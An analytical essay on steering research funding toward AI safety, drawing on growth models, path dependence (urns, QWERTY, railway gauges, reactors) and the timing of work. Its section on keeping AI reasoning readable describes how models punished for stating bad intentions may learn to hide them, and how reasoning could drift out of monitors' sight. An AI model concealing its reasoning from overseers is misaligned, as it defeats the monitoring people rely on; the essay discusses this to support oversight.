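A push that hardly changes the date of AGI can still make a large difference to a small subfield. Suppose a dangerous capability needs 1,000 more units of research and its field does 100 units a year. A safeguard against it needs 50 units, and its field does 5 a year. Both fields grow at a rate of 0.1 per year. Without any push, both technologies arrive at the same time, in about 6.9 years.

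A funder who can add 5 units of research can bring the capability forward by about nine days or the safeguard by half a year. This is because, when each technology arrives, 5 units equals half a year's work in the safeguard's small field but a fortieth of a year's work in the capability's large one. Steering can therefore matter where general acceleration hardly does. For the same reason, delaying the capability by half a year would require removing about 100 units of research from its field, which is a whole year of its present output.

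| Field | Present yearly output | Remaining work | Yearly output at arrival | Gain from 5 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capability | 100 | 1,000 | 200 | 9 days |
| Safeguard | 5 | 50 | 10 | 6 months |
| Dangerous capability, ten times the work | 100 | 10,000 | 1,100 | Under 2 days |
| Safeguard, ten times the work | 5 | 500 | 55 | 33 days |

In this example, the push gains twenty times as much time in the small field as in the larger one, at either distance. But it gains less time as the distance grows, even for the safeguard.

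Whether half a year is enough to change the order depends on how close the two dates would otherwise be. Suppose a forecaster thinks either technology could come first, by up to ten years, and considers every gap equally likely. Advancing the safeguard by half a year then has a 1 in 40 chance of putting it ahead of a capability that would have come first. Advancing the capability by nine days has a 1 in 800 chance of putting it ahead of a safeguard that would have come first. If the capability still comes first, advancing the safeguard shortens the time without protection. Greater technological distance probably also lowers the chance of changing the order, because forecasts of the gap become less certain and the push gains less time.

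Safety research often helps capability research too, and RLHF is the usual example. The harm is limited because much more work goes into the capability than into the safeguard. Even if all 5 units of work on the safeguard also counted toward the capability, the capability would arrive only nine days sooner, while the safeguard would arrive half a year sooner. Christiano similarly expected safety work to contribute a small part of total capability progress, because few people do safety research and most of them aren't trying to speed AI up. He allowed that particular cases could be exceptions. For example, a safety method that makes AI much more profitable could attract far more investment than the research itself cost.

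AI safety is still a small field, but it is growing quickly. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* used a language model to classify every paper accepted at three leading machine learning conferences since 2019. It counted nine safety papers in 2019 and 999 in 2026, with one of that year's conferences still to come. Safety's share of accepted papers rose from 0.3% to 8.3%. These numbers depend on which borderline papers the classifier counted as safety, and they leave out the preprints, reports and blog posts where much safety research appears. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, which covered AI research worldwide through 2023, also found fast growth from a very small base.

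Going from nine papers to 999 in seven years means doubling about once a year, or a *g* of about 0.67. If the safeguard's field grew that fast and the capability's field grew at 0.23, the 5 units would bring the safeguard forward by about seven weeks and the capability by a little over five days. The safeguard would still gain about nine times as much time as the capability, but this is less than half of its earlier advantage.

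The growth also affects how much of a push is additional. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a connection to one of the safety organisations, programmes or funders that the analysis tracked. In 2026, only 150 of the 954 papers with available text did. The analysis probably missed some connections, but most of the growth seems to have come from researchers outside the dedicated safety organisations. A funder who pays for ten papers in a popular area may therefore be paying for work that others would soon have done, in which case the effective push is smaller than ten papers. Funders had less reason to worry about this in the early years. The same count found only nine papers on AI control, which develops ways to use AI systems safely even if they are trying to cause harm. Some parts of the field may therefore still be as neglected as the whole field was in the early years, although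 the count may have missed control research that appeared elsewhere.

### Would faster AI reduce other risks?

When Beckstead wrote about distance, he was asking instead whether speeding up advanced AI as a whole would raise or lower the total risk of human extinction. Earlier AI leaves less time to make it safe. But safe AI that arrived early could shorten humanity's exposure to other dangers, as in Bostrom's argument for hastening superintelligence.

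He took his numbers from an informal survey of participants at a conference on global catastrophic risk in Oxford in July 2008. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) reported in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* that the median participant put the chance of human extinction before 2100 at 19%. The median estimates for extinction from specific causes were 5% for superintelligent AI, 5% for molecular nanotechnology weapons, and 2% for the worst engineered pandemic.

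Beckstead subtracted the 5% for AI from the 19% total, which left 14 percentage points for everything else. He spread these evenly over the 85 years from 2015 to 2100 and assumed that safe advanced AI would make the other risks negligible from the day it arrived. Each year of acceleration then removes one year of other risk:

14 ÷ 85 ≈ 0.16 percentage points

To cancel this benefit, the risk from AI would have to rise by the same amount, from 5% to about 5.16%, a relative increase of 3.29%. For five years of acceleration, the break-even relative increase is 16.47%.

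Beckstead didn't estimate how much AI risk would rise, because he could find no simple and reasonable way to model it. Instead, he gave an example. If it took 20 more years of safety research to halve the risk from AI, each lost year of research would add 0.125 percentage points of risk on average. This is less than the 0.16 points that acceleration would remove, so acceleration would make humanity slightly safer. But if ten years of research could halve the risk, each lost year would add 0.25 points and acceleration would be harmful. The two effects balance at about 15 years. Whether acceleration helps or harms therefore depends on how productive safety research is, and the survey contains no information about that.

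The break-even increase for one year of acceleration depends just as much on how AI risk compares with other risks. It falls to 1.18% if the two are equal, and to 0.12% if AI is ten times as dangerous as everything else combined. Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, put the ratio close to ten, so he thought speeding AI up was still a bad idea under the model.

The survey is weak evidence for any of these ratios. Sandberg and Bostrom asked readers to take the results "with a grain of salt", partly because the results exclude people who gave no answer, some of whom may have meant zero. Subtracting one median from another also gives only a rough estimate of the remaining risk. Beckstead had little confidence in the estimates. He also noted that the 5% presumably already depended on assumptions about when AI would arrive and how much people would have prepared by then, so changing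 the arrival date would undermine one of the model's inputs.

### Distance and preparation

Beckstead's table starts from a given number of years of acceleration, and the growth model estimates how large a push is needed to gain those years. In the example with 10 units remaining, a 1-unit push gains half a year and reduces other risk by about 0.08 percentage points. With 100 units remaining, the same push gains 33 days and reduces other risk by about 0.015 points. The time lost for safety research shrinks in the same proportion. If nothing else changed, greater distance would make general acceleration less important but would not affect whether it is good or bad on balance.

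But Beckstead guessed that if AI comes much later, people are more likely to be adequately prepared for it, and other dangerous technologies will probably exist already. Both points make acceleration look better when AI is far off, because losing a year of preparation does less harm and an earlier arrival removes more of the risk from those other technologies. The returns to safety research might even diminish so much that a somewhat earlier arrival makes no appreciable difference to how well prepared people are.

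Preparation might instead become more productive as AI advances, because researchers would have better systems to study. In that case, the harm from acceleration depends on which stage of development it shortens. Losing a year just before AGI is probably much more serious than losing an earlier year when researchers have nothing realistic to test.

Beckstead also warned against spreading other risks evenly over the century. If advanced AI would arrive in 2050 and atomically precise manufacturing in 2060, AI already comes first, and speeding it up does not reduce the risk from the manufacturing technology. If the dates were reversed, a few years of acceleration could prevent much of that risk. An average of 0.16 points a year does not show this difference. Safe AI might also not remove some dangers, such as nuclear weapons.

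Bostrom's (2026) model in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* includes the term that Beckstead left open. Bostrom assumes that the risk of catastrophe at launch falls as safety work continues, and asks how long it is worth waiting. The best wait is longest when safety progress is fairly slow. Very fast progress soon makes the risk small, so there is little need to wait, while extremely slow progress reduces the risk too little to justify the delay.

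Bostrom recommends launching immediately or after a short delay in many cases, but this depends on his counting the interests of people alive today, who have about 40 years left on average and could live far longer if superintelligence cured ageing. An average of 40 years left corresponds to a constant 2.5% yearly risk of death, about fifteen times the yearly extinction risk in Beckstead's model. Delay therefore looks much worse to Bostrom than to someone concerned only with extinction.

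Neither Beckstead's model nor the growth model covers which kind of AI arrives. Beckstead treats advanced AI as a single invention, though he acknowledges that faster progress could change which country or company builds it first and how much hardware is available at that point. He also leaves out catastrophes short of extinction. The growth model leaves out whether a push fades or attracts further work, and whether progress in AI speeds up later research. It also treats all units of research as interchangeable. In practice, doubling the number of researchers may not double the output, and some research can't begin until other research is finished. Hardware may matter more than either of these problems. If AGI can't be built until a certain amount of computing power is available, finishing the research a year early doesn't change the arrival date unless the research also reduces the computing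 power needed.

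## Whether a change of direction lasts

Steering research toward a subfield can put it ahead today and still make no difference to AGI if the lead disappears before AGI is built. The further away AGI is, the more it matters whether the lead shrinks or grows over time. Suppose a funder raises a safety subfield's share of AI research by 10 percentage points. If that gain shrinks by a tenth each year, 5.9 points remain after five years and 0.4 after thirty. If it instead grows by a twentieth each year because early success attracts more researchers, it reaches 12.8 points after five years and 43 after thirty.

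### How a lead fades

A lead gained by steering research often fades because other researchers would eventually have found the same result, and the steering makes no difference from the point when they would have found it. If they have a 10% chance each year of reaching the result independently, the chance that they still haven't is 59% after five years and 4% after thirty.

Other funders and researchers may also offset a push into a subfield. When one funder enters, others may decide that their money is no longer needed there, and researchers may leave for less crowded topics. A new method can also make the whole subfield obsolete. After Google released the language model BERT in 2018, most earlier techniques for processing language became irrelevant. Much the same happened to older image-recognition methods after AlexNet, a neural network, won a major competition in 2012.

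Funders take months or years to react, however much research gets done in that time. Rediscovery and obsolescence depend more on how much research gets done, so Kaufman's measure, the amount of work remaining, is a better guide to them than calendar time.

A subfield can stay ahead even after its share of research returns to normal. In the fading example, the extra research equals 10% of the field's yearly work in the first year, 9% in the second, 8.1% in the third and so on. If the field stays the same size, this adds up to about one year of the whole field's work. Thirty years later, the subfield is still ahead by whatever part of that work others would not have done by then.

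Some products of research also last longer than others. AI safety researchers in the late 2000s would have struggled to invent a technique applicable to today's models. But if the field had been larger in 2009, it would have had more professors by 2022, and so more students. Datasets can also outlast the methods researchers first tested on them. A funder who expects a long wait and a change of methods therefore has reason to pay for people and datasets rather than techniques.

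The philosopher Toby Ord has considered when advancing progress has a permanent effect. He imagines humanity having in 999 everything it actually had in 1000. The date itself wouldn't return civilisation to its old schedule, so he would expect the technology of 2025 to arrive in 2024. In practice, he thinks an advance is more likely to last if it covers many sectors or a sector that drives the others, and if it extends the frontier instead of helping someone catch up. A critic objected that the effects of programmes people can measure, such as those in global health, disappear within a few centuries at most. Ord replied that such programmes don't advance the frontier. The disagreement matters less for AGI, because most forecasts put it years or decades away, and a lead only has to last until then.

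Ord's conditions are hard for steering to meet. If all of AI research moves forward by a year, no part of the field remains on the old schedule, so the advance has a good chance of lasting, but it doesn't change the order in which technologies arrive. A push in one subfield can change that order, though the rest of the field may catch up. The effect of the push is more likely to last if other safety work builds on the result, as it might with a good test for deception.

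### Increasing returns

The economist Brian Arthur studied the opposite process, in which a small lead grows. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), he imagined an island where cars arrive all at once and people can drive on either side of the road. At first they use both sides. But driving on the same side as most other drivers is much safer, so once one side gets far enough ahead by chance, the remaining drivers join it. An event as small as a dog running into the road on the first day might decide which side wins.

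Arthur says a technology has increasing returns when it becomes more valuable as more people adopt it. This can happen because engineers learn from experience and improve it, or because more equipment works with it. Arthur's model has two technologies and two kinds of buyer who arrive in random order. Puffert's *Path Dependence* gives a numerical version in which each buyer gets 10 points from the technology they naturally prefer and 8 from the other, and each technology gains a point for every ten people who have already adopted it.

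At first, buyers follow their own preferences and the lead wanders like a running count of coin tosses. Once one technology is more than 20 adopters ahead, it is the better choice even for people who would have preferred its rival, so everyone adopts it from then on. Reaching that lead takes about 440 buyers on average. A head start of five adopters raises a technology's chance of winning from 50% to about 62%. Winning back the people who would have preferred the losing technology takes a subsidy of just over 1 point per buyer when the leader is 30 adopters ahead, and more than 8 points when it is 100 ahead.

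With diminishing returns, the same model has the opposite outcome, and early accidents average out. Hydroelectric power, for example, becomes more expensive as engineers use up the best dam sites, so wider adoption makes the alternatives more attractive. A research subfield can have either kind of returns. Trained people and shared software make further work easier, but each solved problem leaves fewer easy ones.

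Mathematicians use urns to study whether a change lasts. In a Pólya urn, someone draws a ball at random, then puts it back with another ball of the same colour. The balls can represent research projects, and the colours the paths they follow. *The Enduring Appeal of the Probabilist's Urn* (Mailler, 2023) shows that if the urn starts with one red ball and one blue, red's long-run share is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. Its expected value is 1/2. Adding one extra red ball at the start raises this to 2/3. Adding it after 100 evenly split draws, when the urn holds 51 balls of each colour, raises the expected share only to 52/103, an increase of about half a percentage point.

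An extra ball changes red's share less when it is added late, because the urn already holds many balls from earlier draws. The number of draws still to come doesn't matter in this urn, since red's expected share stays where the extra ball put it.

Under other rules, the effect of the extra red ball at the start fades or grows. If each draw adds three balls of the drawn colour and one of the other, the extra ball raises red's expected share by 17 points at first but by only 1.7 points after 100 draws, and the difference eventually disappears. Mailler gives a similar example in which the urn settles at the same mixture even if it begins with a million red balls and one black. The effect grows if each draw adds one ball of the drawn colour and the chance of drawing a colour is proportional to the square of its number of balls. With two red balls and one blue, the chance of drawing red is then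 4 in 5. One colour eventually makes up almost the whole urn, and the extra ball raises the chance that this colour is red from 50% to about 88%.

| What happens at each draw | Long-run effect of one extra red ball at the start | Effect of the same ball after 100 even draws |
|---|---|---|
| Three balls of the drawn colour and one of the other | None | None |
| One ball of the drawn colour | 17 points | 0.5 points |
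| One ball of the drawn colour, with chances based on squares | 38 points | 7 points |

In the general urn, the chance of adding a red ball can be any function of the current share of red balls. According to *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth* (2025), three groups arrived at this model independently in the early 1980s, and Arthur belonged to one of them.

These models imply that a long distance to AGI favours steering only if the subfield reinforces itself strongly and is still young when it is steered. Even if AGI is far away, the field may not be young, because researchers may have already settled on their main methods, tools and chips. A subfield can also be young inside an old field, as research on controlling untrustworthy AI systems is today.

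A recent simulation supports the idea that feedback matters more than the size of a head start. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) modelled two rival economies developing AGI, one of which starts three months to two years ahead. The follower caught up in about 20% of runs, and where capital adjusted quickly, this share hardly changed with the length of the head start. When the gap lasted, though, a longer head start made it larger, and the share of runs in which the leader became a hundred times richer within twenty years rose from 46% to 62%. The follower also gained much more from acting while the gap was small.

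The 20% depends on the very wide ranges from which Sytsma drew the model's inputs, so it is not a forecast. Nations also have money and factories to reinvest, whereas a subfield of AI safety mostly has papers and people.

### Keyboards and railways

The most famous example of increasing returns is the QWERTY keyboard. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, traces it to Christopher Sholes, who rearranged an alphabetical layout in the late 1860s and early 1870s to stop his machine's typebars from jamming. The arms maker Remington finished the design in 1873. By the start of the 1880s there were only about 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States, and some rival machines had no typebars, so they didn't need a layout that prevented jams. The home row of one competing layout held ten letters that could spell more than 70% of English words. Yet by the mid-1890s the industry was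 moving to QWERTY.

David's explanation is touch typing, which appeared in the late 1880s and was adapted to Remington's keyboard from the beginning. Employers bought the machines that trained typists could use, and new typists learned the layout that employers had. Manufacturers could change their keys cheaply, but typists couldn't easily change their habits, so manufacturers switched to the layout typists already knew.

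Economists have argued ever since about whether this left the world with a bad keyboard. August Dvorak and a colleague patented a rival layout in 1932, and the US Navy tested it in the 1940s. David cites the Navy's finding that faster typing repaid the cost of retraining within ten days of full-time work. The Library of Congress (2023) puts the reported increase in production at about 74%, but adds that the government considered Dvorak's layout again in 1956 and decided within months to keep QWERTY. Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was inferior. As Puffert recounts, they showed that the experiments behind the strongest claims for Dvorak's layout were dubious, and cited ergonomic studies that give it an advantage of at most 2 to 6%.

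Reason's *Typing Errors* (1996) accepts that the past influences the future, but rejects the bolder claim that it traps markets in choices that no longer make sense. Steering depends on a claim between these two, that a small early event can decide which option wins, whether or not the winner is worse. If Dvorak and QWERTY are almost equally good, an accident could easily decide between them.

The more relevant challenge is that QWERTY may have won on merit, in which case the effect of an early push for a rival might have faded. Liebowitz and Margolis inferred this from the fierce competition between early manufacturers. Kay (2013), in *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY*, likewise concludes that QWERTY and its foreign variants were efficient adaptations to their users' needs. But Puffert points out that Liebowitz and Margolis never answered David's argument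 about typing schools. They suggested that manufacturers could have trained typists on other layouts, but gave no evidence that manufacturers did so in the years that mattered. QWERTY shows that a standard can last more than a century, but it is weaker evidence that a small push in the 1880s could have produced a different one.

Railways are a better example. According to Puffert, more than half of the world's railway routes use a gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches because the engineer George Stephenson was used to it from horse-drawn coal tramways near Newcastle. Most engineers have preferred a broader gauge. None of the original equipment survives, but Stephenson's gauge has lasted about two centuries because new track has to fit existing trains and new trains have to fit existing track.

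Liebowitz and Margolis also objected on theoretical grounds. People who can see that a path leads somewhere bad have a reason to leave it, and whoever owns a better technology can make money by helping them. In another of Arthur's examples, one technology starts with a payoff of 10 and gains one point for every ten adopters, while its rival starts at 4 and gains three. If people choose one at a time, they all pick the first, though the second would eventually be much better. But the second technology's owner could subsidise the first twenty buyers, using about 63 points in total, and after that people would choose it without help.

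This argument supports steering in one way, because it shows how a temporary push can have a permanent effect. But the owner has to know which technology will turn out better and expect to profit from it. Nobody owns AI safety in this sense, and many of the people who would benefit from it are not customers of any AI company. Philanthropists and governments can pay instead, but they have the same difficulty predicting which technology will turn out better. Expectations can even make matters worse, since Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, found that rational guesses about what others will adopt can strengthen the tendency to settle on one option. In *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for 'historical economics'*, David replies to his critics that the policy implications of path dependence are subtler than they had presumed.

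### Reactors and clean cars

An industry can stay with a design it committed to before knowing which was best, as happened with nuclear power. Light-water reactors, which use ordinary water as a coolant, dominate the market today. But in the first years of civilian nuclear power, gas-cooled reactors seemed likely to win (*Pressuring light water*, Nuclear Engineering International). *Nuclear Power Reactors* (Cowan, 1990) attributes light water's dominance largely to early adoption and heavy development of the design, which the US Navy had chosen for its submarines. Experience with those reactors gave light water a lead that its competitors never made up.

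The commercial market did little to correct this. The first suppliers sold 14 complete plants at low fixed prices and lost heavily on them, according to the US Department of Energy's *Innovation Pathway Study U.S. Commercial Nuclear Power* (2017). Electricity companies took the low prices as a sign of what later plants would cost. By the time they had real information about construction and operating costs, they had already ordered most of the plants that exist today.

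Cowan says that experts considered light water inferior, but whether it was is hard to test because no other design has had as much money and experience. The case is stronger evidence that a change of direction can last, since a military decision of the 1950s still shapes the reactors that countries build. It is less encouraging about small efforts, because the Navy's programme was enormous compared with anything a charitable funder could do.

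*The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (Daron Acemoglu, Philippe Aghion and colleagues, 2012) models an economy whose scientists can improve either clean or dirty technologies and choose whichever research is more profitable. Each invention builds on earlier ones of the same kind, so if dirty technology starts ahead, scientists keep improving it and its lead grows. A research subsidy or a carbon tax can reverse this. If clean energy is a good enough substitute for dirty energy, the policy can be temporary, because clean research becomes more profitable once clean technology has caught up. If it is a poor substitute, the support has to continue. In either case, delay makes the switch harder because the dirty technology's lead keeps growing.

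Aghion and another group of economists tested part of this theory on car industry patents from 80 countries. Firms facing higher fuel prices patented more electric, hybrid and hydrogen technology and less combustion engine technology. Firms that had worked on clean cars before, or whose inventors were near others working on them, were also more likely to patent clean technology. This is some of the best evidence that a direction of research can reinforce itself, since it concerns what inventors do and not just what customers buy. The same effect makes it hard for firms to move away from combustion engines, which had the longer history of research.

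In AI, capability research has the long history and the large market. A safety method is most likely to survive the end of its funding if companies come to want it for their own reasons. Companies kept using reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, because it made chatbots more useful. A method that only adds costs may need funding or regulation for as long as it matters.

### Do researchers choose the path?

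AI has its own version of the keyboard debate. In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), the computer scientist Sara Hooker argued that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even if other ideas are just as good. Researchers had most of the basic ideas behind deep neural networks by the end of the 1980s, but lacked machines that could train large ones cheaply. Graphics chips, designed for video games, turned out to do the necessary arithmetic very well. Chipmakers have since built hardware specially for neural networks, which makes it even more expensive to try ideas that need different hardware.

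Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that building human knowledge into AI programs helps only for a while. In chess, Go, speech and vision, general methods that could use more computing power eventually outperformed such programs by a wide margin. If Sutton is right, a push toward hand-designed systems will fade even if it starts well, because computing keeps getting cheaper.

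The two essays conflict less than they seem to. Sutton explains why methods that can't use more computing power lose, but he doesn't show that only one method can use it, and the chips that exist partly determine which methods can. Steering research toward one of two approaches that both improve with scale could therefore have a lasting effect, especially while the hardware is still undecided. A shift toward an approach that stops improving probably won't last.

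Some safety researchers go further and argue that researchers can't choose their field's paradigm at all, because they have to use whatever works. In the 1980s, many computer vision researchers treated their subject as applied mathematics because they liked the properties of mathematical solutions, but deep learning later replaced most of that work. Safety researchers may likewise want AGI to be a system whose behaviour people can prove theorems about, but their preference won't make such a system competitive.

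This is a good reason to distrust a push whose only advantage is that its results would be safer. But it is easier to call a paradigm's success inevitable in hindsight. In 2022 the same researchers thought that reinforcement learning looked ready to be replaced by new methods. Two years later it was central to training the first reasoning models, combined with the large language models that might have replaced it. Paradigms can also merge, and then people have to decide which parts of each to keep.

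Another argument is that the time for influence ends once the basic ideas are settled. Other people had worked out the principles of aerodynamics decades before the Wright brothers tested their early flyers. On this view, if AGI is less than ten years away, researchers have already done most of the important theoretical work, and it is probably unwise to start a research career that will take five years to produce anything. If AGI is less than five years away, the best strategy may be to move quickly toward engineering.

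The argument is plausible for the most basic ideas, and it fits the urn, in which a ball added late has little effect. But the argument assumes that a technology is a single choice, when it is a series of them. Aircraft designers still had to choose between propellers and jets long after the Wright brothers flew. Language model developers were still making important decisions about training after they had agreed on the underlying design. Each new decision can act like a new, smaller urn, in which a ball added early has more effect.

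### Keeping AI reasoning readable

One such decision concerns how AI systems reason. Since 2024, companies have trained models to write out intermediate steps, mostly in ordinary language, before they answer. A person or another AI system can read these steps and sometimes catch a model planning to cheat on a task. In 2025, researchers from several leading AI companies and outside institutes jointly asked developers to preserve this way of checking models and to consider it when they choose how to train and design new ones.

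The ability to monitor models by reading their reasoning may not last by itself. If developers punish a model for writing down bad intentions, it may learn to hide them and behave just as badly. If they reward only correct answers, its written reasoning may drift into shorthand that people can't follow. Engineers could also build models that do most of their reasoning in internal numbers and never turn it into words. That might be more efficient, because a sentence can hold much less information than the network's internal state.

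The models that companies released in the months after the appeal still wrote most of their reasoning in understandable language. But this reasoning doesn't always show what led a model to its answer, so it could stay readable and still become less useful for oversight. In 2026 the effort still depends mainly on voluntary restraint, and little more than a year is too short to show whether it will last. Even if a gain faded by 10% a year, as in the earlier example, nine tenths of it would remain after the first year.

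The effort to keep models reasoning in written text has some increasing returns. Companies that build monitoring tools around that text would have to replace them if they gave up written reasoning, and engineers also use the text to find mistakes. The main threat is a method that lets models reason much better without words. The first company to find one would gain by using it, and its competitors would have to follow or fall behind. A shared rule could remove some of that pressure, but it would be much easier to agree on before any company has such a method.

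## Knowing which direction to push

Giving a subfield a lead that lasts until AGI is valuable only if the funder picked the right subfield. The right one is harder to identify when AGI is technologically more distant, and path dependence can preserve a bad early choice as well as a good one. Whether to push now or later therefore depends on how much the funder can expect to learn by waiting and what would be lost in the meantime.

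### What a wrong guess costs

If a mistake does as much harm as a success does good, the expected value of a push is proportional to 2*q* − 1, where *q* is the chance that the funder has chosen the right direction. This factor is 0.1 when *q* is 0.55 and 0.8 when *q* is 0.9, so a funder who is 90% sure can expect to do eight times as much good with the same money as one who is 55% sure. The less certain funder could spend seven eighths of the budget on reaching 90% confidence and still expect the remaining eighth to do as much good as the whole budget would have done at 55%.

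A mistake may do more or less harm than a success does good. If a mistake only wastes the effort, the factor is *q*. If it does twice as much harm as a success does good, the factor is 3*q* − 2, which is positive only if the funder is more than two-thirds sure of the direction.

| Chance the direction is right | A mistake wastes the effort | A mistake does equal harm | A mistake does twice the harm |
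|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.1 | −0.35 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 |

Which column applies depends on the work. A theorem that nobody uses is wasted effort, but a technique that makes AI more profitable without making it safer could do harm. Nielsen and others argue that some safety research has plausibly sped up progress toward superintelligence.

### How distance adds to the uncertainty

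Whether a line of research makes AGI safer depends partly on how developers end up building AGI, and any discovery before then can change that. Suppose a researcher could pick the safer of two approaches with 90% accuracy if AGI needed no further breakthroughs. Suppose also that each breakthrough has a 20% chance of changing AI so much that the researcher's choice becomes no better than a coin toss. After *k* breakthroughs, the chance that the choice is right is:

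*q* = 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.8^*k*

Three breakthroughs reduce *q* to about 70%. Nine reduce it to about 55%, which lowers the value of the push from 0.8 to about 0.1. If each breakthrough had only a 5% chance of upsetting the choice, *q* would still be about 75% after nine. Nobody knows the real figure. But the formula depends only on the number of breakthroughs, so nine in three years reduce *q* as much as nine in thirty.

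Getting closer to a technology doesn't always settle whether it is protective. Nielsen found that well-informed people disagree about the same technology, with some calling it obviously defensive and others obviously offensive. Many analysts thought Ronald Reagan's plan to shield the United States from long-range missiles would undermine deterrence, even though a missile shield sounds defensive. A shielded country would have less to fear from retaliation, so it would be more able, and perhaps more willing, to strike first. The plan might also have provoked the Soviet Union into something rash.

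People disagree in the same way about brain-computer interfaces, which connect the brain directly to a machine. They might amplify human thinking and put people on a more equal footing with superintelligent AI, or they might let companies and governments influence and even dominate individuals. Nielsen thinks the result probably depends on developers' choices, such as who owns the devices and how secure they are. Even vaccines, which he considers clearly protective overall, can help an attacker who denies them to the other side.

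One example from AI itself is Bostrom's 2002 proposal to hasten superintelligence to protect against nanotechnology. Nielsen replies that superintelligence would make matters worse if it helped attackers more than defenders, and he suspects that few people today would count work on it as differential development. In 2002, more people worried publicly about nanotechnology than about superintelligence. Now the reverse is true, and Nielsen wonders how much people's judgment of what counts as differential development just reflects the danger they have in mind. Yet he is gradually coming to think that humanity may need superintelligence to develop protective technologies. Bostrom also wanted to promote surveillance, which Nielsen expects to increase risk by default.

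These disputes limit what a funder can learn by waiting. Engineers can find out how many missiles a shield would stop, but its effect on the risk of war also depends on how rival governments react. Nielsen recommends that people regularly re-evaluate whether a line of work is protective, seek independent opinions from varied sources, and study which past technologies had surprising consequences. This is sensible, but re-evaluation helps only if the funder can still change course, which becomes difficult once the work has attracted other researchers and companies.

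### Early and late work

*The Timing of Labour Aimed at Reducing Existential Risk* (2014), an essay by Toby Ord for the Global Priorities Project, asks which kinds of work are best done early. Ord's case for waiting is based on what he calls nearsightedness. The further in the future a threat is, the harder it is to see what form it will take, how likely it is and how best to deal with it. Someone who spends a decade making self-improving AI safer may later learn that another risk mattered more, that a different part of AI was the critical one, that policy work would have achieved more, or that mainstream AI researchers were about to solve the problem anyway.

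Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done now could have less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later, partly because later researchers will have better tools. He didn't derive the figure, but several moderate losses multiplied together can produce it. For example, the research might have a 70% chance of addressing the right risk, a 50% chance of taking the right approach and a 50% chance of being work that nobody else would have done. If later tools would also halve the effort needed, the research has 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 9%, of the value of work that suffers none of these losses. The gap between current and later research is smaller than this because later research would suffer some of the same losses. But it would be wider if misdirected research can do harm, since Ord treats such research only as wasted.

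Other effects favour early work. One is course setting, or finding a better direction and switching to it. The sooner a movement does this, the less effort it spends going the wrong way. Another is self-improvement, which in Ord's sense is a lasting gain in ability that needs little upkeep. A university degree is worth more at the start of a career than near the end, and an organisation that becomes more efficient or less likely to collapse benefits for longer if it does so early.

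Growth means using work now to get more work later. Money invested at a few percent a year can buy twice as much labour after two or three decades. Ord thought that an hour spent early on persuading people to join a cause could well produce a hundred hours of later work. He warned that recruitment levels off once the easiest people to reach have joined, and that growing too fast can change a movement's values or make it more likely to collapse.

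He concluded that early effort should go mostly into these activities and into flexible resources, such as money and political influence, that stay useful whichever risk turns out to matter. He thought research on specific risks should mostly come later, except for research that shows whether a risk is credible, earns the subject academic respect or gives supporters something concrete to support.

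Ord relied on surveys whose median dates for roughly human-level AI were 2040 and 2050, so he was planning for 25 to 35 years. He recommended this emphasis for the following decade, which ended in 2024. For someone who now expects AGI in the early 2030s, growth has little time to produce results, so specific research is the better choice by Ord's own reasoning. Someone who expects AGI in 2050 is still in roughly the position he described.

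Uncertainty about when AGI will arrive is another reason to do some specific research early. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) pointed out that only people working now can prepare for AGI that arrives soon, while many others will have the chance to prepare if it arrives late. To gauge how badly nearsightedness affects present work, he also asked five researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute how relevant that work is to AI arriving within 20 years, compared with AI arriving 20 to 70 years away. Their guesses for the ratio were 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 and 3.

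These ratios are hard to reconcile with a penalty as large as Ord's. If present research on distant AI had a tenth of the value of later research, the median ratio of 1.5 would mean that present research on nearer AI had only 15% of that value. Either the researchers thought nearsightedness was severe even over short periods, or they thought Ord had exaggerated it for long ones, but we can't tell which from five guesses made without discussion.

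Hanson went further than Ord and also argued against building the field early. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he said that people will know more later, that money saved now leaves more to spend then, and that useful preparation usually starts from concrete designs. He imagined asking people in the year 1000 to deal with nuclear war or social media addiction. In his view, building a field makes sense only if it takes roughly as long as the time until somebody needs it.

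Hanson's conclusion depends heavily on his belief that human-level AI was probably at least a century away. The growth of AI safety research since 2019 suggests that a field can take most of a decade to build, so this research hardly started too early if AGI arrives by the middle of the century. Hanson also allowed for exceptions, above all if AGI might appear suddenly and leave no time to act afterwards. If the average wait were two centuries but a sudden arrival were equally likely in any year, the chance of it next year would be 0.5%, which he agreed was high enough to justify doing something now. But he thought other people overestimated the probability of a sudden arrival.

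### Serial depth

Some research has to be done in stages, each of which depends on the one before. Ord calls this serial depth and compares it to building a skyscraper, where builders have to finish one storey before they start the next. If a safety method requires five stages that take at least two years each, it will take at least ten years however many people work on it. A funder who starts four years before AGI can complete at most two of the stages, even with a hundred times the money.

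Ord was least certain about this effect. Saving all the research for the final year would obviously be a mistake, but he couldn't say how many years ahead it should begin. The examples he knew from business involved a couple of years at most. He was also unsure how the benefit compares with the risk of working on the wrong problem. In the skyscraper example, an early start helps only if the builders have chosen the right site.

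Some safety researchers give serial depth more weight. They argue that even if most safety work takes place shortly before AGI, a project that needs one year more than it has will fail. Agreement also takes time, because every organisation that can build dangerous AI has to understand the safety methods and use them. Mathematicians can agree on a new proof within months, but a safety method that adds costs will probably spread more slowly. Evolution and plate tectonics took decades to become widely accepted among scientists. Bias in machine learning became a widely shared concern in about five years, but shared concern is far short of the established, legally binding rules that engineers follow when they build bridges.

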